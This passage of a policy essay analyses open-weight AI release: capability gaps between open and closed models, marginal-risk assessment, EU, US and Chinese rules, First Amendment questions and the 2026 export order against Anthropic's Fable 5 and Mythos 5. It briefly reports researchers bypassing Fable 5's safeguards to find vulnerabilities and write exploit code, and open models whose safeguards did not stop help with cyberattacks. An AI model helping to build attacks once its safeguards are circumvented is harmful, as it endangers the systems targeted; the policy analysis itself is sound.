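CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be level with those of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, although it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. The newest estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, which found that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

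| Estimate | Ability compared | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

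These rows can't be read as one trend because each organisation used its own tests. Epoch AI's two estimates of the general gap use the same index and differ by only about a month. For cyber, only AISI's results allow a comparison over time with broadly similar tests. Its earlier measurement was a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, which suggests the cyber gap narrowed until the summer of 2026. It may have widened since, because two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so Barry's estimate puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before those jumps. But Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a sign that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview have arrived. Both could be right, since two models can both build complete attacks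 while one does so less often or on easier targets.

The gap also varies by subject. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described it as only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI and AISI then tested it together on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* put the average for the leading American models at 76.2%. A government that looked only at general ability would have badly overestimated Kimi K3's ability to write attacks.

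Public benchmarks may also overstate the performance of open models. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the four-month gap Epoch AI estimated could be closer to eight months. But the people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies, which may serve slightly worse versions of open models and make the gap look too large.

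Even a perfectly measured gap in months would not show how far behind open models are in ability. Epoch AI's average gap of four months in 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models began to improve twice as fast, a four-month gap would amount to 16 points. Open models would be much further behind in ability, but defenders would have no more time than before.

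### Marginal risk

The gap describes how open models compare with closed ones, but someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know its marginal risk, or how much danger the release would add to what already exists. Kapoor and co-authors proposed six steps for assessing this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the attack and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm would happen without open models.
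3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of what the open model adds.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews earlier work on several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and finds it too incomplete in most cases to establish the marginal risk, which is the risk open models add to that from existing technology. The fifth step in the paper's framework for assessing this risk, which considers how easily people can defend against new harms, is easy to overlook. If a model helps criminals write more convincing phishing emails, but filters catch these about as well as the old ones, the extra harm may be small.

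Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain attack succeeds 1% of the time with ordinary tools, 3% with models that people can already download, and 4% with a new model. Publishing the new model adds 1 percentage point, so in 10,000 attempts, attackers would succeed 400 times instead of 300. Together, the existing open models and the new one add 3 points over ordinary tools, but 2 of those points would remain if the developer kept the new model private.

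This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but a cheap new model might tempt more people to try. If attempts rose to 15,000, there would be 600 successes, and the release would have added 300 instead of 100. A model's price matters as well as its skill. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was worse at the attack, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

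Someone also has to decide which tools belong in the baseline. Without its safeguards, a closed model might raise the success rate to 6%, but that matters only if attackers can get it to help. Comparing a new open model with what a closed model could do in principle makes the open one look safer than it is. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

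OpenAI carried out the best-known assessment of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and plenty of computing power. They trained gpt-oss-120b further to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking contests. They then compared the resulting model with other open models and with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time.

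The altered model did worse than o3 in both fields, and o3 itself was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. The difference was small in biology. On a test of troubleshooting and practical laboratory know-how, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang, and other leading open models did about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly improve open models' abilities in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

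The design was sound in the most important respect, because it tested a version that an attacker might make instead of the one that OpenAI released. Comparing that version with other open models measures marginal risk better than comparing it with o3, which was available only through a service that OpenAI could monitor. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its finding applied to the models and methods of August 2025. Attackers can keep improving an open model with techniques that did not exist when its developer tested it.

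### A baseline that keeps moving

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it misses the risk that builds up over a long series of them. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that raises the success rate of the attack above by 1 percentage point. Each can truthfully say that its model adds very little, yet the rate climbs from 3% to 13%. A government could guard against this by also measuring the increase from a fixed date and limiting the total. It would then have to block the release that reached the limit, even if that model was hardly more dangerous than the one before, which seems harsh but is unavoidable with any limit on a total.

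A model's marginal risk also depends on the order of releases. If two developers have equally capable models, either of which would raise the rate from 3% to 4%, the first to publish adds 1 percentage point and the second adds nothing. If each expects the other to publish anyway, both can claim a marginal risk of zero, and the rate still goes up. A careful developer might wait for a careless rival to publish first so that its own model looks harmless.

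The first developer to release a model's weights can affect how later releases are judged, as Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a licence that permits almost any use. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model. From then on, a developer could point to it as part of the baseline, whether or not two weeks had been long enough to evaluate it.

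The same reasoning applies to benefits, though supporters of open release mention this less often. If a comparable open model already exists, researchers and small businesses gain less from another one, though they may still benefit if, for instance, they distrust the first model's developer. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and wants the United States to build a competitive open alternative. An American model of equal ability would be useful to people who won't use GLM-5.3, and its marginal risk would still be low.

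A version of this argument reportedly reached Washington. On 13 July 2026 The Washington Post reported that the government and the AI industry were discussing a framework for releasing open models. The framework might use the abilities of leading Chinese open models as a reference line, and American models that did not exceed it might get through the process faster. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* points out that the report rested on one anonymous source. No draft or agency document had appeared, the White House had not confirmed the discussions, and it was unclear which abilities officials would compare. Some people described the proposal as a ban on American models that surpassed Chinese ones, which the original report did not support.

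The idea has some logic, because an American company that withholds an ability foreign users can already download prevents little harm and may lose customers. But according to the essay, an American model with equivalent abilities could still add risk by being more reliable or easier to get. A reference line would also let Chinese developers set the American standard, since each more dangerous Chinese release would raise the line without any official deciding that the new level was acceptable. Where the line fell would also depend heavily on the test used. On a test of general ability, Kimi K3 would have set the line close to the frontier, and an American model that could write attacks more than twice as often as Kimi K3 might still have fallen below it.

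## How laws treat open-weight release

A reference line based on Chinese models would be one way to decide which American weights developers may publish quickly. Governments can also pay developers to publish weights, leave publication unregulated or ban it, and most rules and proposals fall somewhere in between.

| Approach | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The government helps developers publish weights | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
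| Exempt | Duties on closed models do not apply to open ones | White House testing framework, as reported in August 2026 |
| Monitor | Developers may publish while officials watch for danger | US Commerce Department report, July 2024 |
| Exempt until dangerous | The exemption ends when a model reaches a threshold | EU AI Act |
| Release in stages | A few users, or a hosted version, come first and the weights later | Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 (voluntary) |
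| Require permission | Nobody may publish until an authority approves | MONITOR Act (proposed) |
| Forbid | Nobody may publish, or nobody may import, certain weights | Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill to ban trade in AI technology with China |

A law can also treat open-weight and hosted models alike. California's SB 53 defines deployment as letting third parties use, modify or copy a model, so publishing the weights brings the same duties as hosting the model. But identical duties can be impossible for an open developer to meet. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that AI proposals often assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. An open developer can't fully meet a duty to shut a model down, for example, because it can't switch off copies on other people's machines. The drafters of California's vetoed SB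 1047 eventually limited that duty to copies the developer controlled. Slater reports that open-source developers have won changes to other California proposals more recently, but says this takes legal and technical expertise.

### The EU exemption

A general-purpose model qualifies for the EU AI Act's exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or make very large users ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify because a company with more than 700 million monthly users has to request its own licence. A provider may still require credit and place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

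The provider also cannot charge for the model. Offering it free to universities but charging businesses would disqualify it, but selling optional extras would not. Finally, the provider must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and how to use it.

A provider that meets these conditions does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

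The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk. In the earlier compute example, the 30-billion-parameter model would qualify under a permissive licence. The 400-billion-parameter model is above the compute threshold, so its provider would have the same duties as the provider of a closed model unless it rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

The exemption mostly removes duties about information, some of which is already supplied by publishing the model. The extra duties for systemic risk are meant to prevent serious harm, and an open licence does not make a cyberattack that uses the model less harmful. The preamble adds that early notice is especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because enforcement is harder after release.

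This design seems sound, although it shares the weaknesses of the compute threshold it relies on. A small model distilled from a dangerous one would keep the exemption until the Commission designated it as a systemic risk. The benefit to open developers is also modest, since the exemption mainly spares them paperwork.

An open release can also reduce other companies' duties. The EU's code of practice waives its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. The waiver reflects marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free.

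### Collecting evidence before restricting

The Biden administration's policy was not to restrict open models but to prepare to do so if necessary. The *Recommendations* in the July 2024 report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence about the marginal risk of open models either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. A ban would have made the missing evidence harder to collect by limiting what researchers and regulators could learn from the models.

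NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. Officials would keep a list of possible harms, each with an early indicator, a threshold and possible responses. For attacks on water utilities, for example, the indicator might be the share of simulated attacks that the best closed model completes. Once that share reached 50%, the government might require tests before anyone published the weights of a model with similar abilities.

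Open models tend to gain closed models' abilities later, so NTIA wanted audits of some closed models, compulsory if necessary, partly to find out what open models would soon be able to do. It warned against relying on size to judge a model's abilities. The 2023 executive order's definition of a powerful model referred to tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion, outperformed the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

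If a model crossed a threshold, the government could require a licence before release, allow only hosted access, or keep the model from the public entirely. NTIA thought measures other than restricting models would often work better, such as controls on physical materials or better phishing filters.

NTIA calls the time between when an ability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open one the "policymaking runway". An ability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open model, so restrictions work best before then. By recent estimates, open models are about four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If testers took six weeks to confirm that a new closed model had a dangerous cyber ability, officials would have about two and a half to five and a half months left to act.

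Waiting for evidence is therefore reasonable only if officials are collecting it and have a response ready. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its report was only advisory and left others to set the thresholds. Six months after the report, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned it.

### The White House exemption of August 2026

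In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt. He wrote on 29 July that Nvidia had organised an open letter in response. Slater says that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed the letter, which asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out.

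Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. Masnick argues that the restrictions it wanted would remove everything that makes open models good. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them servers, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never published the weights of one.

The administration's framework for voluntary testing exempts open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported on 5 August that it would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their sources were three people who described private conversations anonymously. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the industry's campaign helped secure the exemption.

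The case for the exemption is reasonable. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so officials could foresee most of what open models would later be able to do by testing the closed ones first, much as NTIA had proposed. The government also wanted to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose its lead over China, and a burden on American open developers would not apply to their Chinese competitors.

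But a review before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The framework would apply to a model like Osprey, from the earlier example, if its developer hosted it but not if the developer published the weights. The exemption makes sense only while closed models give reliable warning. A specialised open model might reach a dangerous level before any closed model does, and then there would be no such warning.

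Officials could probably end the exemption for open-weight models easily. Executive Order 14409 defines the models it covers by their cyber abilities, and the exemption appears only in the unpublished framework. If open models suddenly caught up with closed ones, the administration could cover them without a new order or a vote in Congress, and the public might not find out for some time.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

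The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its sponsors, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the outline called for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and left states free to adopt stronger rules. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

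As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of their development. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. By then, at the present rate of progress, open models would probably have overtaken today's best closed ones.

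A developer that wanted to publish weights would have two concerns about the draft. The first is that the developer might need the government's permission to publish. Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. If the evaluators were late, the draft would have much the same effect as a licence if the developer had to wait for the tests to finish, but would only create a power to block releases if the developer could publish anyway. The second concern is that the standards might require developers to monitor users, which an open developer could never do.

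The other concern is liability for altered copies. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule seems meant for cases where, for example, someone downloads an open model and tells it to tidy a database, but it breaks into another company's server instead. If a criminal removes the model's refusals and orders it to attack a hospital, the action is intended, so the rule would not obviously apply. The hardest case is when a small firm fine-tunes the model carelessly and makes it behave erratically. The original developer's liability would depend on whether the altered copy still counted as that developer's model.

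Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned version unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Almost everyone who removes a model's refusals uses far less, so responsibility would have stayed with the original developer. The EU's threshold of a third of the original model's compute has a similar result. A rule about unintended actions does not by itself make developers liable for every altered version, though a developer could reasonably fear that the SAFE AI Act would follow these examples.

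The liability rule would be hard on open-weight developers because, unlike companies that host their models, they can't watch for misuse or charge customers enough to cover insurance. But if the person running a modified copy is anonymous or bankrupt, someone who is seriously harmed may have no one to sue but the developer. A sensible compromise might hold the developer responsible for dangers it could have found by testing realistic modifications before release.

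### Releasing weights in stages

Staged release would address some of these concerns by delaying full release, which cannot be reversed. OpenAI tried it in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two outside researchers had published a replica of the full model, so withholding the original no longer kept a comparable model from the public.

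Developers can also release a model to some groups before others, as Z.ai did when it gave security partners a two-week preview of GLM-5.3. NTIA considered a government version of this staged release, in which officials would set guidelines on which abilities developers make available, in what form and to whom. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tying a model's openness to its demonstrated safety.

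A developer could host a model for six months before releasing its weights. During that time, the developer would see how people tried to misuse the model and which safeguards failed. But the model's refusals would still be in place, so the developer would learn little about what people could do once they had removed them.

Delaying the next stage of a release helps only if people use the time. Two weeks may be enough to repair a web browser but not the control software in hundreds of water plants. The developer must also be willing to stop the next stage if it sees certain results; otherwise it is only postponing a decision it has already made. Staged release looks most promising for cyber abilities, because defenders can repair specific flaws, and less promising for biology.

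### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The US government has also tried to encourage open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The following month, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the nonprofit Ai2 to build fully open models for science.

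Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any company claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

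The think tank argues that people choose Chinese open models partly because American releases are irregular and hard for developers to plan around. Regular releases would let software companies build on American models with some confidence that better ones were coming.

The plan has the advantage of encouraging companies to publish their models, by offering antitrust protection in return, without forcing them to. But a company might refuse the deal if it cared little about the protection or feared losing too many customers to its own free models.

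A company that wanted the protection but not the competition would also benefit if its model failed the evaluations, because it would then have nothing to publish. Congress could reduce this incentive by requiring the company to offer a safer or weaker model instead. The evaluators would also have to resist pressure to pass a dangerous model just because a release was due.

### Chinese rules on publishing weights

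Chinese developers lead in open models, and China regulates public AI services closely but model downloads much less. Its 2023 interim measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A developer that published weights but ran no chatbot would therefore seem to fall outside the measures, while a company that used those weights to build a public chatbot in China would be covered.

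The measures still influence what developers publish. Most large Chinese developers also want to run services in China, and training one model that satisfies the content rules is cheaper than maintaining two, so a foreign user may download weights shaped by Chinese censorship. But the content rules give developers little reason to withhold a model that is good at writing cyberattacks, and the 2023 measures did not require Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3.

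China's government has other tools to restrict releases. In 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could restrict model weights in a similar way, but it has a commercial reason not to, because China would lose some of the foreign users that its open models have attracted.

### What hosting sites and cloud companies can enforce

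If a government forbade the release of a model, it would have to rely heavily on the companies that store and run weights. NTIA mentions that hosting platforms could be required to remove restricted models or limit who can get them. A large American platform would probably comply. Removal would hinder casual misusers and stop many businesses from using the model, since they do not want to build products on illegal software.

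A platform can easily find exact copies of a banned model by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and checking every upload against it. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one of the model's billions of weights. People routinely fine-tune models or store the weights less precisely to save memory, and either step makes the check miss the copy. The platform could compare the weights for broader similarities or test how a suspected copy behaves, but both methods take more work and would sometimes flag models that aren't banned.

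Banned weights would also continue to circulate elsewhere. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on a file-sharing network. Meta demanded that websites take down links to it, but people kept copying the weights. Even a large model is easy to copy. GLM-5.3's weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive and can be downloaded in about 43 minutes at one gigabit a second.

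Running the largest models is harder than storing them, so cloud companies are a useful second point of control. They can refuse to offer a banned model as a ready-made service. Enforcing a ban is harder when a customer rents a bare machine and brings its own software, because the company would have to inspect private files, which the customer may encrypt. The company might notice that a customer was running a large model but not know which one. A customer could also use a foreign provider or buy its own hardware.

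A ban would therefore restrain ordinary businesses more effectively than the attackers who motivated it. It might still be worthwhile in the months after a new ability appeared, when only a few developers had it and none had published it, because stopping one American developer could give defenders time. Once a comparable foreign model was available, the ban would mainly deprive Americans of an American version. NTIA similarly says that how well restrictions work depends heavily on whether other countries adopt similar ones.

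### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A US ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. NTIA said restrictions would need constitutional analysis but did not attempt it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech, so the best guides are older cases about computer code.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form in which programmers write software, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether it also protects model weights is a harder question, and a court could reasonably decide either way. An algorithm sets the weights, and nobody can read an idea from a list of 400 billion numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a developer's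 choices about training data and behaviour shape them.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. A rule aimed at function must serve a substantial government interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban on all open weights would probably fail that test, since most open models pose no serious danger. A rule limited to models that showed a dangerous ability in testing would have a much better chance of passing.

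The type of danger might affect the outcome. A model that breaks into computers by itself performs a function, much like the DVD program, but one that explains how to grow a virus conveys information. A court might therefore see a rule against releasing the second model's weights as a restriction on content and apply a stricter standard.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said a film censor must go to court promptly, prove its case there and hold up the film only briefly in the meantime. If the same rules applied to weights, Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a court ruling before the government blocks a model, would be easier to defend in court than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day orders. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that these procedures are not required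 for permits that have nothing to do with content. Whether they apply to weights may therefore depend on whether judges regard a dangerous model as a tool or as speech.

The closest precedent for dangerous technical information is a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. The case shows that a court may stop publication when the possible harm is extreme, but that such an order quickly becomes pointless once the information is available elsewhere.

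A ban on Chinese weights would raise the question of whether Americans have a right to receive them. Foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive publications from other countries. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, largely because the app collected data on Americans. That reasoning fits a chatbot hosted in China but fits downloaded weights poorly, because a person can run them on a computer that sends no data back. The government would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes.

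## Export controls on models, weights and hosted access

American law has far more ways to control technology leaving the country than to keep foreign technology out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Officials designed this system for things like machine tools and blueprints, but between January 2025 and June 2026, two administrations tried to apply it to AI models. The Biden administration wrote a general rule on model weights, which nobody enforced. After the Trump administration sent a private letter to one company, two models went offline worldwide.

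### What counts as an export

Suppose an American developer has a closed model whose weights are under export control. Sending the weights to an office in London is an export. If the London office sends them on to São Paulo, that is a re-export, and American law still applies even though they were already abroad. Passing them from one company to another inside Brazil is an in-country transfer.

The developer can also export the file without sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Giving a copy to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco is therefore a "deemed export" to Canada. Green card holders do not count as foreigners under this rule.

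Published information mostly falls outside these controls. Software or technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, as with a textbook or a program on an open website. It is excluded because a licence requirement can't keep a foreign government from getting information that is already public, and because the First Amendment protects the free flow of information.

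Because the exclusion covers published weights, a cautious staged release could face more export control than an immediate public one. A developer might need a licence to email controlled weights to one researcher in Beijing, but not to post the same file online for anyone to download, including that researcher. Sharing the weights with a few vetted foreign partners might also require a licence, because it would not count as publishing them.

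Commerce can narrow the exclusion and has already done so for some encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make gun parts. Doing the same for weights would invite the First Amendment challenges described earlier and would work only on weights that nobody had published yet.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model at the time met that threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the control was aimed at future models.

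Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule's limits on controlled weights varied by country. Nobody could export them to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and staff vetting. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips.

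The rule exempted open weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. The threshold for closed models rose automatically as open models advanced. For example, if someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need protection under the rule.

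This adjustment built marginal risk into export law, using a similar approach to the EU code of practice's waiver of its security commitment. But the adjustment would have let a Chinese developer loosen American controls by publishing a larger model, as would the reported plan to judge American open models against Chinese ones. A distilled open model could also have matched a controlled closed one without moving the threshold.

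On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Seven Republican senators had complained in April that the rule would push foreign buyers towards cheap Chinese substitutes. Their complaint was mainly about chips, but the decision to rescind also covered the control on weights.

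In May 2025 the administration announced a rescission of the rule and stopped enforcing it, though many accounts say that it rescinded the rule then. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). The plan was to withdraw parts of the old rule and issue a more streamlined one. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained a provision that refers to 4E091.

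No working control on weights has replaced it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling them. No general rule is being enforced, but this conclusion understates what the Commerce Department is willing to attempt with its older powers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

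The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said its tests showed that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration.

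If Anthropic's tests were right, this bypass added almost no marginal risk. The tests don't show whether a better bypass could have exposed Mythos 5's abilities, which was presumably the government's larger worry. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it says government testers later agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

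This was an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce does not have to publish such a letter or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

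Export law gave Commerce no power to stop an American in Ohio from using Fable 5, but the model went offline there because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies build a model into their own software, so a French employee of an American bank might use Fable 5 without logging in to Anthropic.

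Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted the model offline for everyone and knew the order would have that effect. Its best evidence is an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The report makes the argument plausible but doesn't show what Commerce expected when it sent the letter. Other critics suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

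Commerce relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, it said it had evaluated the "diversion risks" (the chance that the models would reach the wrong people), according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter exempted only Mythos 5, and only for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that the remaining requirements stayed in effect "until further notice". For a few days, some customers were again using Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the safer version was still offline.

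| Date of letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2026 | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 June 2026 | No change | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June 2026 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Mythos 5 was no longer legally restricted after 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the final letter, which says a licence is "no longer required" for either model and expressly includes deemed exports. Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted because of Anthropic's announcement the same day. Fable 5 would return to users worldwide, it said, but Mythos 5 was back only for a set of American organisations while the company coordinated wider access with the government. Anthropic had always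 limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. After 30 June it chose those partners in consultation with officials, but the limit did not come from a licence requirement.

The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a company that sued over the order, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides for neither a hearing nor an appeal. Despite the firm's involvement, its description is easy to accept, since it isn't obvious when a company would have broken a promise to "work with" the government.

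### The two legal grounds

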